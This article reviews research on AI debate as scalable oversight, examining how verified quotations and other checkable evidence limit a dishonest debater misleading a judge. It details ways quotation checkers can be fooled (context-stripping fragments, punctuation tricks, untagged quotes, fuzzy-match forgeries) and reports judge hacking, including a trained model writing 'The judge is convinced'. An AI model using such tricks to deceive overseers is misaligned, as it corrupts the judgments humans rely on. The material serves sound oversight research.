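# Checkable evidence in AI debate: quotations, code and sources as limits on misleading a judge

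## How a debate judge can be misled, and what checkable evidence changes

AI debate is a proposed method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than the people responsible for them. Two AI models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a less capable model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each model gains by exposing faults in the other's case, so in principle a judge who couldn't find the answer alone only has to follow the argument until one side runs out of replies. Researchers intend debate mainly for training, with the judge's verdicts as the reward from which the models learn.

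In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a game between two debaters. Both see a question, and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads everything and names the winner, following a simple instruction such as to prefer whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

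The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater who lies can be beaten by an opponent who refutes the lie, and the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may be true in some settings and false in others. They give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday, in which one debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Each statement changes what a sensible judge would choose, and the debate ends when neither debater can say anything more that would change the judge's mind.

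This hope has a mathematical version, in which the judge is a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only moderately with the size of the question q. Alone, H can solve the problems in the class P. If one expert supplies an answer x for H to check, H can solve problems of the form ∃x H(q, x), the class NP. Adding an opponent's reply y gives ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), and a polynomial number of alternating turns reaches PSPACE, every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. For example, to count the primes in a range, one debater states the total and the number in each half, and the other names the half where the count is wrong. They keep halving until they disagree about one number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

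In each of these formulas, H receives all of q and carries out the last test itself, without having to trust anyone. The holiday debate has no such last step. Suppose the expedited service really takes two months, and the second debater knows it. The first debater can point this out, but unless the judge knows about passports or can look it up, the refutation is just another assertion the judge can't check.

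### When the judge cannot see the facts

When a question concerns material too large to show a judge, such as an enormous image, Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of it, provided that they cannot falsify what they reveal. Otherwise the judge could not tell who was right, as when two debaters argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails and nobody uncovers it.

The coin is the simplest case of a general problem. Suppose two debaters argue over a question about a text the judge cannot see. The text could be S, which makes answer A correct, or S′, which makes answer B correct. Whichever text is real, the debater defending the wrong answer can say, word for word, what an honest debater would have said if the other text were real. The judge then reads the same transcript in both cases, so even a careful judge can do no better than the guess they could have made before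 the debate. This assumes the dishonest debater can keep the invented text consistent under questioning. Many debaters can't, but a method for supervising very capable systems shouldn't depend on that weakness.

Suppose the debaters can now show the judge passages that a checker, a program or tool independent of both debaters, has matched to the text. The debater arguing for B can quote only what S contains. The invented S′ must fit every passage that either side has shown, including those the honest debater chose to make S′ untenable. Any false story that fits the quoted passages can still mislead the judge, and there may be many such stories.

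The first debate experiment had this structure. Irving and colleagues showed two game-playing programs a handwritten digit and hid it from the judge, an image classifier. The programs claimed different digits and took turns revealing one pixel each, up to a total of four or six. They could not lie about a pixel, but a dishonest player could choose pixels that would fool the classifier. The honest player had the advantage overall. The lies that succeeded were concentrated in a few digits, and passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was particularly easy. This was probably because players could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest player could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. Quotation has the same limitation, since no single passage shows that something never happens in a story.

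A companion game, which was tried only informally, has human players argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Each player may reveal one pixel in the whole debate. A player who claims that a certain spot is green risks being proved wrong, because the opponent can reveal a pixel there. An opponent who chooses not to has in effect conceded the point. The possibility of a check therefore constrains many more claims than the players actually check.

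These checks address the judge's ignorance, but judges also make mistakes about things they can see. Judge exploitation means winning through the judge's errors or ignorance instead of through the truth of the answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) use "judge hacking" for the danger that AI systems will learn to exploit a judge's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases. Training can produce crude versions of this that checking quotations would not stop. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where an AI judge supplied the reward, a model that argued without an opponent began using impersonation and remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

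### The hidden-passage debate and QuALITY

Researchers cannot easily test debate on systems far more capable than people. Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, so that a gap in knowledge stands in for the gap in ability. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into the hidden-passage debate. The debaters read a long story that the judge does not read, and the judge answers a question about it using their arguments and the short excerpts they choose to reveal. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same setup with language models as the debaters.

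Both teams change the original game by assigning one debater the correct answer and the other a false one. The terms "honest debater" and "dishonest debater" refer only to these roles, whatever the debaters' intentions. Because one debater always argues for a false answer, the experimenters can count misleading wins, meaning debates where the judge chooses the false answer.

The stories and questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built to test whether models understand long texts. Its articles are roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words long. Hired writers, most of them with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, read each article in full and wrote multiple-choice questions with four options. Other readers then answered the questions under a time limit. They saw the question first, then had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords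 and five more seconds to answer. A question counts as hard if most of these readers got it wrong but readers with unlimited time agreed on the right answer. The readers with unlimited time also chose the most tempting wrong option, which the debate researchers use as the dishonest debater's answer.

Michael and colleagues narrowed the pool further, keeping only questions that need more than a sentence or two of context, so that one well-chosen quotation would not settle the debate. They also limited how much a debater could quote. By the end of an average debate between human debaters, the judge had seen 3.5% of the story.

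Both teams used only the science fiction in the dataset, which is unusually well suited to studying misleading evidence. Most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so few human judges will have read them, and a judge who doesn't know the plot has only the debate to go on. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. An AI judge may well have seen the stories in training, so Khan and colleagues also asked their judges the questions with no debate. Models trained to be helpful and honest tend to concede when told to defend something false, but Khan and colleagues found that they concede less often with these stories, because a long story usually contains many lines that make the tempting wrong answer look right.

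Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one adviser, the consultant, argues for a single answer and the judge asks questions before deciding. The consultant's answer is false half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training a model on people's ratings of its output, which can reward a model for sounding right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

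Hiding a text from the judge models only one kind of superiority, which is knowing facts the judge lacks. Future systems may also reason better than their judges, and a quotation does not close a gap in reasoning. Both teams concede this. Carro and colleagues give their debaters no private text and instead have a stronger model argue before lay people or weaker models. The limitation restricts what hidden-passage results can show about debate in general, but it matters less for checkable evidence, where the case of interest is a judge who lacks the facts. Even there, stories make the method look better than it is, because everything relevant to the answer is in one document that either debater can quote.

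### Four questions to ask of a cited item

An invented example, much shorter and easier than anything in QuALITY, shows how far a check on quotations reaches. The debaters have this text and the judge does not:

> Holt kept the outer door shut. "You would bring the fever in with you," he told the supply pilot over the radio. That night he wrote in his log that the fever was only an excuse. He had sold the winter stores in the spring, and the pilot had orders to count them. At dawn he filled the empty crates with gravel and let her in.

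The question is why Holt kept the pilot outside. The correct answer is that he wanted to hide the missing stores, and the tempting wrong answer is that he feared infection.

With no checks, the dishonest debater can invent a plot in which the pilot coughed as she spoke, two of the crew had already died, and Holt wept as he turned the key. The honest debater will deny all of it and tell the judge about the gravel, but the gravel will sound no more likely to the judge than the coughing. A check for *authenticity*, which tests whether a cited item exists as stated, prevents some of this. The checker in these experiments simply compares strings of text, so it will not find "The pilot coughed as she spoke" in the story. It will also reject an altered line in which Holt writes in his log that the fever was "spreading".

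A string-matching check will pass "You would bring the fever in with you", because the words are in the story exactly as quoted. The dishonest debater can offer that line as proof that Holt feared infection, but it shows only what Holt told the pilot, not whether he meant it. String matching cannot establish *support*, which is whether the cited item bears out the claim it is cited for.

A judge who read the sentence about the log would see at once that the line about the fever is misleading, but the dishonest debater has no reason to mention the log. This is a failure of *completeness*, meaning that someone has left out evidence that would change the verdict. Whether the judge gets that evidence depends heavily on the protocol. In a debate the honest debater can quote the log, but a consultancy has no opponent to do so, and asking the consultant for contrary evidence may not help. When Khan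 and colleagues read through the consultancies their judges got wrong, they noticed that a judge who gets no contrary passage cannot easily tell whether the consultant is honest and has none or is dishonest and hiding one.

*Source reliability*, meaning whether the source of the cited item is accurate, hardly arises in fiction. Holt can lie, but whatever the narrator states is true in the story. Suppose instead that the station were real and the only document were Holt's official report, with the entry "Pilot refused admission on medical grounds". The quotation would be authentic, it would support the claim, and nothing in the report would contradict it, but the entry would still be false. Experiments on stories cannot show how a judge would handle such a case.

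The dishonest debater might also make a claim without quoting anything, such as that Holt had lost a brother to the same fever. The checker has nothing to test, so the invention gets through. But the claim is weaker than it would have been, because the honest debater can now demand the passage. If none appears, the judge can infer from how debaters behave that the passage probably doesn't exist, though a careless judge may not. Sound evidence doesn't guarantee a sound verdict either. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) left the facts of their detective stories unchanged and still moved people's verdicts by altering how one side argued.

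Authenticity is thus the easiest of the four to check mechanically, but checking it still leaves much room to mislead the judge. Khan and colleagues nevertheless regard it as indispensable. In their paper's limitations section, they restrict their results to set-ups in which debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, they write, a debater with the incorrect answer could "simply create an alternative narrative" in which that answer is correct, and a judge without access to the story could not find out. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman likewise designs debate so that the judge can check the evidence in the arguments.

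Khan and colleagues expect that evidence to take different forms in different fields, such as quotations from trusted sources, simulators for mathematics, and experimental data for physics. They also note that a strong model can know things from its training that it cannot easily cite and that no particular tool can easily verify.

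## How quotation checking works

Khan and colleagues told their debaters that "an external fact checker" would verify their quotations, but this checker was a program that only compared strings of text.

### From the debater's draft to the judge's transcript

A debater puts a pair of tags around each quotation in an argument. The program changes the tagged words to lower case and removes the punctuation. It does the same to the whole story, then looks for an exact match. It replaces the debater's tags with ones that mean "verified" if it finds a match, or "unverified" if it doesn't. The words between the tags stay as the debater wrote them.

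Let T be the story, q the quotation, and n(x) the text x after lower-casing and stripping punctuation. The program verifies q exactly when n(q) appears as an unbroken run of characters in n(T). Suppose a debater in the Holt example tags "He had sold the winter stores in the spring." The story has a comma after "spring" where the debater has a full stop, so a search for the raw characters would fail. After normalisation, both versions read "he had sold the winter stores in the spring", and the quotation passes.

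Under this rule, a quotation copied character for character always passes. Any piece cut from a passing quotation also passes, because it too is an unbroken run of text in the story.

The labelled argument then goes into the transcript. Khan and colleagues run three rounds, and in each round both debaters write at the same time, after reading the labelled arguments from earlier rounds. An opponent can therefore point out an unverified quotation in the next round, and the debater who misquoted can try again with the right words. Nobody can reply after the last round, so the judge has only the labels for checking quotations made in that round.

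The checker also runs before the judge reads an argument. For their main experiments, Khan and colleagues had the model write 16 drafts of each argument. The checker labelled the quotations in every draft, and a second model, which like the judge could not see the story, chose the most persuasive draft. If that model marks down unverified quotations, this step removes many misquotations. Some debaters also had a critic, a model with access to the story, which was supposed to catch quotations that didn't match or had no tags, but it could itself misquote the story when suggesting a better line.

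The program checks only tagged quotations, so a debater can avoid an "unverified" label on an invented line by putting it in ordinary quotation marks without the tags. The only defence is to tell the judge to distrust every quotation without a "verified" label, but some AI judges still believe unverified quotations.

### How the versions differ

In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran from February to August 2023, a web interface certified quotations and highlighted them in yellow, so the judge could see which words came verbatim from the story. The judge had to take the debater's word for everything else. Each turn could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of certified quotation.

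Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) describes tags and labels much like those of Khan and colleagues, in experiments that trained Anthropic's model Claude 2 to debate. The check used a regular expression, a rule describing a pattern of characters to look for. Radhakrishnan calls it somewhat strict, and a quotation with a harmless slip got the same "unverified" label as an invented one. The judge's instructions explicitly ruled out untagged quotations, meaning anything in ordinary quotation marks. Debaters could quote as much as they liked.

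Each of Radhakrishnan's debaters wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, so neither could object to a misquotation or correct one. The labels could still affect how the debaters learned to quote. The reward in training depended on how strongly the judge leaned towards one answer, so a judge who distrusted unverified quotations would reduce the reward for using them.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) gave debaters two turns in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* and used labels equivalent to "quote" and "invalid quote".

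Researchers who extended the method to Wikipedia articles and expert explanations of science questions kept the two labels but asked debaters for a "passage" instead of a "quote". Models asked for quotes tended to pick lines of dialogue, so they found nothing to take from an article without characters. The researchers also told the judge that the checker runs only after the debaters finish their arguments. This order is sensible because a debater who could write labels could mark its own passages as "verified". A careful implementation would also delete any such label found in a draft.

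Some newer debate experiments have no single hidden text to match against. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI debaters argue over factual claims and draw on reference sources, so it also matters which source a line comes from. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses mathematics problems, and no participant has any tools. A judge who reads only one side's solution is warned that the solver may cite results that don't exist. The judge must count a solution as wrong if it relies on an advanced outside result without proving it, even if the result is real. This rule works without a checker, but it rejects some honest citations, as a strict quotation matcher does.

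### How much a debater may quote

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, each of the two debaters can quote 250 characters per round, so a round can reveal 500 characters, or about 1.8% of an average story of 27,700 characters. Human debaters together quoted 362 new characters per round over an average of 2.7 rounds, so by the end judges had seen about 980 characters, or 3.5% of the story. A consultant gets 500 characters per round so that consultancy can reveal as much per round as debate. Human consultants quoted more per round and went on for longer, and their judges saw 5.8% of the story.

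The limit hardly mattered for the AI debaters in the same study, which were versions of GPT-4. The two together quoted only 127 new characters per round, and 35% of what they quoted repeated something already in the debate.

A limit is necessary because a debater who could quote without end could hand the judge the whole story. The judge would then know as much as the debaters, and the experiment would no longer test what it was built to test. A limit per turn doesn't prevent this by itself if the judge decides when to stop, as Michael and colleagues' judges did. At 500 characters a round, 56 rounds would be enough to reveal an average story. So they also charged the judge for time. The judge's score is

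log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who gives each answer 50% and stops at once scores −1. A judge who sits through all 56 rounds and ends up certain of the right answer scores −2.75. After 20 extra rounds, even perfect knowledge is worth no more than a guess at the start.

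Outside an experiment, a judge who has time to read the text should do so. The experiment's quotation limit simulates having too little time to read it.

Khan and colleagues limit the whole argument instead, to 150 words per round for each debater and 300 for a consultant, so judges read up to 900 words over three rounds under either protocol. They wanted judges to get the same amount of material in both, and they had found that AI judges favour longer arguments even when those arguments are worse. Quotations count toward the limit, so each quoted word leaves one less for explanation. A debate consisting only of quotations would reveal at most 900 words, or 18% of a 5,000-word story.

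It isn't clear how much debaters would quote if nothing limited them. Radhakrishnan set no limit and found that the amount of quotation stayed roughly constant during training, but planned to penalise any steep rise or any attempt to quote the entire passage. Arnesen and colleagues found that their debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words at the end of training than at the start. That increase is probably good for the judge, and it is far from copying out the story. But it shows that debaters can learn to quote more when quotation wins debates, so a designer shouldn't assume the amount will stay small.

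A drawback of the limit is that some true answers need more room than others. In ordinary English, 250 characters is about 45 words. That is plenty for the Holt story, which is 326 characters long, because a debater could quote three of its five sentences in one turn. In a real story, the evidence may lie in several places pages apart. Under the same limit, the dishonest debater may need only one suggestive line, while the honest debater may need that line's setting, a later passage that overturns it, and enough of the plot to make the connection clear. But the limit also stops a dishonest debater from overwhelming the judge with quotations that an opponent has no space to answer.

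### What the matcher gets wrong

Another invented text shows how exact matching can accept a quotation it should reject and reject one it should accept. The question is who betrayed the crew, and the correct answer is the mate.

> "I never said the captain was a traitor," Lund told the inquiry. "The captain sold the charts?" asked the magistrate. "The mate sold them," said Lund, "for 1.5 million crowns."

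| Words the debater tags | Label | What the story has |
|---|---|---|
| the captain was a traitor | Verified | Lund denies ever saying this |
| The captain sold the charts. | Verified | The magistrate asks it as a question |
| for 15 million crowns | Verified | The price was 1.5 million |
| I never claimed the captain was a traitor | Unverified | The same sentence with "said" for "claimed" |
| The mate sold them ... for 1.5 million crowns | Unverified | The same words with "said Lund" between them |

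The first case passes because the checker accepts any piece of a true quotation. The debater has cut off "I never said", and the remaining words are copied accurately but mean the opposite of what they meant in context. Khan and colleagues' program can also produce a fragment like this by itself. When it shortens an argument that exceeds the word limit, it may cut a quotation in the middle. It then closes the tags, and the checker tests whatever is left. If the story had "The captain was a traitor, or so the mate claimed", a cut after "traitor" would leave "The captain was a traitor", which the checker would mark as verified.

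The second and third cases come from stripping punctuation, which removes question marks along with stray commas and turns 1.5 into 15. If Lund's ship were the *Hope*, lower-casing would make "Lund had lost *Hope*" and "Lund had lost hope" the same string. A plain search for characters also ignores where words begin, so unless the programmer guards against it, "lawful orders" will pass the check in a story that contains only "unlawful orders".

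The checker also tests each quotation separately. A debater could write that it was "the captain" who "sold them", with tags around both phrases. Both phrases are in the story, so both would be labelled "verified", even though the sentence is false. An opponent can answer all of these tricks by quoting the full sentence from the story, but only if the opponent notices them and has room left under the character limit.

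Rejected quotations can hurt an honest debater who has the facts right. The matcher treats the ellipsis in the last row as an error, although an ellipsis is the normal way to show that words are missing. It would do the same with a name in square brackets in place of "he". The honest debater can avoid both errors by tagging two shorter pieces, but only after learning what the checker accepts.

In practice, such rejections seem to have done little harm. Khan and colleagues reviewed the 161 cases in their final test where human judges chose the wrong answer, and recorded what contributed to each error. Unverified quotations from the honest side contributed to 3% of the misjudged consultancies and none of the misjudged debates. But each of those arguments had already been chosen from 16 drafts, which would tend to remove misquotations. A debater who writes a single draft of a single argument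 might lose more to a strict matcher.

### Possible repairs

Khan and colleagues' program shows the judge the debater's version of a quotation, with a label around it. The easiest fix would be to keep the matching rule but print the words as they appear in the story, with the original capitals and punctuation. The program could do this because finding a match also locates the words in the story. The magistrate's question would then end in a question mark again, and the price would again be 1.5 million.

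Printing the original would not help with "the captain was a traitor", because the debater misleads by leaving out "I never said". The checker could accept only whole sentences, so that the debater would have to quote "I never said the captain was a traitor", which takes 38 characters instead of 25. Longer sentences would use up more of the debater's allowance, and a single sentence in an old-fashioned story may take up most of 250 characters. The rule also does not help when the correction comes in another sentence. Holt's "You would bring the fever in with you" is a complete sentence, and it would still mislead.

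The checker could instead add context automatically, such as the sentences before and after each quotation. This would work well in Holt's case, since he writes in the next sentence that the fever was only an excuse. It would also roughly triple how much of the story the judge reads per round, from 1.8% to about 5.4%. And it would fail whenever the correction is pages away, as it often will be in a 5,000-word story.

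Michael and colleagues gave their judges a little added context through a panel beside the transcript, which listed all the quotations so far in story order. In longer debates, this helps the judge see how the quotations fit together. A debater who quotes an early threat as if it were the final outcome is easier to catch when the threat appears near the top of the panel. But the panel shows only quoted text, so it cannot restore the words "I never said" if neither debater quotes them.

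Labelling quotations with their speakers would deal with another common confusion. In fiction, many quotable lines are spoken by characters, who lie, guess and ask questions. If "The captain sold the charts?" came with a note that the magistrate was speaking to a witness, a judge would give it less weight. But a string search cannot identify the speaker, and much dialogue has no tag such as "said Lund". A language model could supply the names, but the judge would then have to trust that model's interpretation of the story, and exact matching is appealing because it requires no interpretation.

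Fuzzy matching accepts a quotation that is close enough to the original, so it seems a natural way to handle honest near-misses. Researchers have used it in debate projects, but not to label quotations for a judge. Khan and colleagues used it to shorten the stories they trained a debater on, keeping only passages that shared enough short word sequences with quotations human debaters had used. Other researchers ignored differences in punctuation and verb form when measuring how accurately their debaters quoted.

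Fuzzy matching has a serious weakness as a check against a dishonest debater. If the source reads "I never said the captain was a traitor", an honest debater might misquote it as "I never claimed the captain was a traitor", while a dishonest one might forge "I even said the captain was a traitor". Both versions keep seven of the original eight words and five of the seven pairs of neighbouring words. If the program counts single-letter changes instead, the forgery is closer to the original, because turning "never" into "even" takes two changes and turning "said" into "claimed" takes four. On all these measures, any threshold loose enough to accept the honest misquotation will also accept the forgery.

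The two ideas would work better together. The program could use a loose match only to find the passage in the story, then show the judge the story's own words. The judge would then see "I never said" whether the honest debater had misquoted it as "I never claimed" or the forger had changed it to "I even said".

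## Debates limited to evidence, to argument, or allowed both

A quotation checker verifies a debater's quotations but not the rest of the argument. Experimenters can test how much each part affects the verdict by removing one, so that debaters either show evidence without comment or argue without evidence. Few researchers have tried this. Two early experiments let the players show only evidence, and a short appendix by Khan and colleagues compares quotations alone, arguments alone and both together.

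### Pixels without words

The pixel game with handwritten digits was a debate with no arguments. Each player named a digit at the start and had to stick to it. After the last pixel, the judge picked whichever of the two digits better fitted the revealed pixels. Irving and colleagues had trained this judge on images that showed only a few inked pixels, chosen at random.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's wins, liar commits to a digit | Honest player's wins, liar need not commit |
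|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The judge had ten digits to choose from when the pixels were random and only two in the debate with commitment. Having fewer options may have made the debate easier to judge, but the experimenters played separate games for all nine false digits and gave the liar the win if any of them fooled the judge. Before each move, both players also simulated 10,000 continuations of the game and scored the results with the judge itself, so a liar could look for pixels that exploited that judge's weaknesses.

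In the last column of the table, the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, so it can change its claim during the game. The pixels are still true, but most of the gain from debate disappears in the four-pixel game, where the honest player won only 51.0% of the time when moving first. True evidence therefore protected the judge much better when the liar had to defend a fixed claim.

Hidden-passage debates fix each debater's answer in advance, but a debater who can write prose can still change its explanation for that answer. In the Holt example, the dishonest debater could first claim that Holt feared for his own health. If the honest debater then quoted a line showing that Holt was careless of his health, the dishonest debater could switch to claiming that Holt feared for his crew.

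Irving and colleagues compared debate only with randomly chosen pixels, so their results don't show whether the opponent was necessary. A later online post, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, compares debate with consultancy. The judge sees four of an image's 36 square cells. A consultant names a class and chooses all four cells, while in a debate an opponent chooses two of them. When the judge had trained only on random cells, a consultant who could search every combination named the right digit for 90.4% of the images, and a debater facing an opponent did so for 95.3%.

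That result is weaker evidence for debate than it appears, because averaging the judge's guesses over every possible set of four cells gave 93.5% without anyone selecting evidence. The opponent apparently helped mainly by keeping the first player away from rare combinations of cells that fool the judge. When the experimenters trained judges on the cells that players actually choose and told them which digit the first player had named, consultancy reached 94.4% and no version of debate did better than 94.1%. A judge who has learned how players select evidence can allow for it, at least with simple images. Random cells from a picture of a 7 tend to suggest a 7, whereas random lines from a book seldom help answer a question about the plot.

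### True sentences chosen to persuade

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, built a similar game from text. They gave a program, which they call an evidence agent, a passage, a question and one of the possible answers. The agent's task was to pick sentences that would persuade a judge of that answer, and the judge saw only those sentences. In symbols, the agent for answer i looks for the set of sentences E that maximises

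p(i | E, Q, A),

where p is the probability that the judge gives to answer i after reading E, the question Q and the list of answers A. The agent can't add a word of its own. Some agents tried out every sentence on a judge model and kept the best one, while others learned to predict how much a sentence would move the judge.

The passages came from English exams for Chinese students, in which teachers had made the wrong answers plausible. Perez and colleagues used RACE, which has written articles and four possible answers per question, and DREAM, which has dialogues and three possible answers. In one dialogue about the future, each of the three agents found a sentence that made the judge model more than 99% confident in that agent's answer, although only one answer was correct.

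People were harder to sway than that, but a single true sentence still swayed many of them. The table shows how often, on 100 questions from RACE, people chose the answer an agent was defending.

| Sentence the person saw | When the agent's answer was right | When the agent's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| Chosen by other people | 75.1% | 30.4% |
| Chosen by the most persuasive agent | 74.6% | 31.1% |

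One well-chosen sentence roughly doubled the chance that a person would pick a particular wrong answer. The agents succeeded more than twice as often when they had the right answer, but much of that gap existed before anyone saw a sentence, because people could guess the right answer about half the time from the question alone. Seeing the sentence added 22 percentage points for right answers and 15 for wrong ones. The difference was larger on DREAM, where the most persuasive agent's sentences added 36 points for right answers and 10 for wrong ones.

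For model judges on RACE, Perez and colleagues combine right and wrong answers in one figure. After reading a sentence from the most widely persuasive agents, judge models chose the agent's answer more than 46% of the time, compared with 25% when they saw no sentence. Three of every four agents were defending a wrong answer, so even if the models always picked the right answer when an agent supported it, they would have picked the agent's wrong answer at least (4 × 46 − 100) / 3 = 28% of the time. If they picked supported right answers 75% of the time, as people did, the figure for wrong answers would be 36%.

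These judges saw evidence from one side only, as in a consultancy. Judges can choose differently when they see evidence from every agent, as they did on a question about a passage on fire. The passage states that carelessness causes many big fires, which is the correct answer. It also mentions cigarettes, dry grass and hay that catches fire by itself, which correspond to the wrong answers. People who saw only one agent's sentence chose that agent's answer, while people who saw all four agents' sentences chose carelessness.

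Perez and colleagues tested this more widely by letting the agents compete, with each choosing sentences based on what all of them had chosen so far. On RACE, people who read only the sentences chosen by the best agents, about 3 out of 18, answered 73.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.3% with the whole passage and 52.5% with no text. On DREAM, people answered 83.8% correctly with the best agents, compared with 93.0% with the whole dialogue and 43.3% with none of it.

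Competition explains only part of this result. When a simple program picked the sentences most similar to the question, without knowing the possible answers, people answered 69.7% of questions correctly on RACE and 79.1% on DREAM. They did worse with sentences picked by some of the competing agents. One DREAM agent was especially good at finding sentences for wrong answers, and people who relied on its selections got 75.0% right. A more persuasive agent therefore doesn't always help people answer more accurately, even when it can't show them anything false.

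The sentences the agents chose also helped a judge model answer questions about passages longer than those it had trained on. It answered 44.1% correctly from the full passage, 44.7% from random sentences, and up to 50.2% from the agents' sentences, so having less to read doesn't fully explain the improvement.

### Khan and colleagues' comparison

Neither of these experiments has a version in which the players argue in words. Khan and colleagues supply one in an appendix, where they test how much their quotation system matters. They ran debates and consultancies about the QuALITY stories in three forms:

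- The debaters or consultant could only quote from the story.
- They could only argue, with no quotations.
- They could do both, as in the main experiments.

GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, played every role, and the judge again saw only the most persuasive of 16 drafts.

In debate and consultancy alike, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. The appendix describes accuracy with quotations alone as "much higher" than with both, but its text gives no percentages. In the main experiment's debates, which allowed both, the same judge was right about 76% of the time.

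Khan and colleagues attribute the poor result for arguments alone to how easily a debater can lie without quotations. The judge did worse with both quotations and arguments than with quotations alone, which is surprising because a line taken out of a long story can be hard to interpret and an explanation might be expected to help.

Khan and colleagues conclude that free prose of any kind helps the side with the wrong answer. The Holt story shows how this could work. If the debaters can only quote, the log entry in which Holt wrote that the fever was just an excuse settles the matter. If they can also argue, the dishonest debater can answer that Holt was ashamed of his panic and wrote a harder-sounding motive into the log. The quotation still passes the check, but the dishonest debater has changed what it seems to mean. Nothing in the quoted words rules out this reading, so the honest debater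 has to use part of the next turn to argue about Holt's pride.

Limiting debaters to quotations hurts the honest debater less than the dishonest one. A sentence that directly states Holt's motive needs little explanation, but one that only seems to support the wrong answer often needs a debater to explain how. The results from RACE and DREAM fit this account, because single sentences there helped right answers more than wrong ones.

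The result for consultancy is harder to explain, since no opponent can quote the log in reply. A dishonest consultant who can only quote should still be able to pick suggestive lines and leave out the rest. Perhaps such lines are less convincing without an argument to connect them, so the judge notices how little evidence the consultant has. The appendix doesn't test this explanation.

### Other explanations

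Quotations alone may have  succeeded for a simpler reason: the judge probably saw more of the story. If Khan and colleagues kept their usual word limit, a debater who couldn't argue could have used quotations to fill the space that would otherwise have gone largely to explanation. More text from the story would help the judge even if the arguments did no harm. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the main experiment's questions correctly when it could read the whole story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also found that every model it tested as a judge, including the weakest, did best when it read the text directly. The appendix doesn't report how many quoted words the judge saw in each version, so this explanation remains open. An experimenter could test it by keeping the same quotations and deleting the arguments around them.

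Exact quotations might also have helped the judge recall stories it had seen in training. The judge did no better than chance when given only the question, but a few sentences of the original text are a much stronger cue. Human judges who had never read the stories would not have this advantage.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the checker, because it has no version in which debaters quote the story and nobody checks the quotations. The difference between arguments alone and arguments with checked quotations could come partly from the check and partly from asking debaters to quote, since a debater who has to look for a passage may stay closer to the story. For someone deciding whether to build a checker, the missing version matters more than the version with quotations alone.

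The judge was a model in every case, and people may use arguments better. Carro and colleagues found that debate led people to correct their judgments but did not do the same for weaker AI models. Khan and colleagues also have some evidence that people and models respond to different things. Two weaker debaters that AI judges had rated far apart gave very similar results with human judges. Prose that misleads GPT-4-Turbo might therefore mislead a person less, or in different places. GPT-4-Turbo also both chose among the drafts and judged the debates, so the selection could have favoured wording that persuades that particular model.

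Questions about a single story also favour quotation, but Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Suppose Holt's log contained nothing about an excuse, and the reader had to work out his motive from the date of the sale, the pilot's orders and the gravel. The honest debater would need to explain how these fit together, and would struggle if allowed only to quote.

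The post on image debates gives a more general reason to expect arguments to matter more in other settings. A judge with unlimited computing power who could see only a little evidence would gain nothing from arguments, because it could work out for itself everything the debaters might say about that evidence. Arguments help a judge who has the facts but can't see what follows from them, such as someone checking a long proof. The judge in a hidden-passage debate mainly lacks facts. If this is right, Khan and colleagues ran their comparison in a setting where arguments help least.

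The post tested a very small form of argument by letting the players attach one bit, a 0 or a 1, to each cell they revealed. The judge used the bits, but its accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less, apparently because the players mostly used them to repeat the claim the judge had already seen. Four bits can hold far less than a paragraph of English, so this result is little guide to how arguments in prose would affect a judge. The post does recommend that researchers who run debates with arguments also run a version with evidence only.

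As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of Khan and colleagues' comparison, or a similar comparison with human judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the main result to other tasks in which only the debaters can read the text. All but its weakest judge did better with debate than with consultancy or no help. On tasks with no hidden text, debate gave little or no benefit over letting the judge answer directly. The paper also varied the number of rounds and drafts, the order of turns and the judge's instructions, but it did not test removing quotations.

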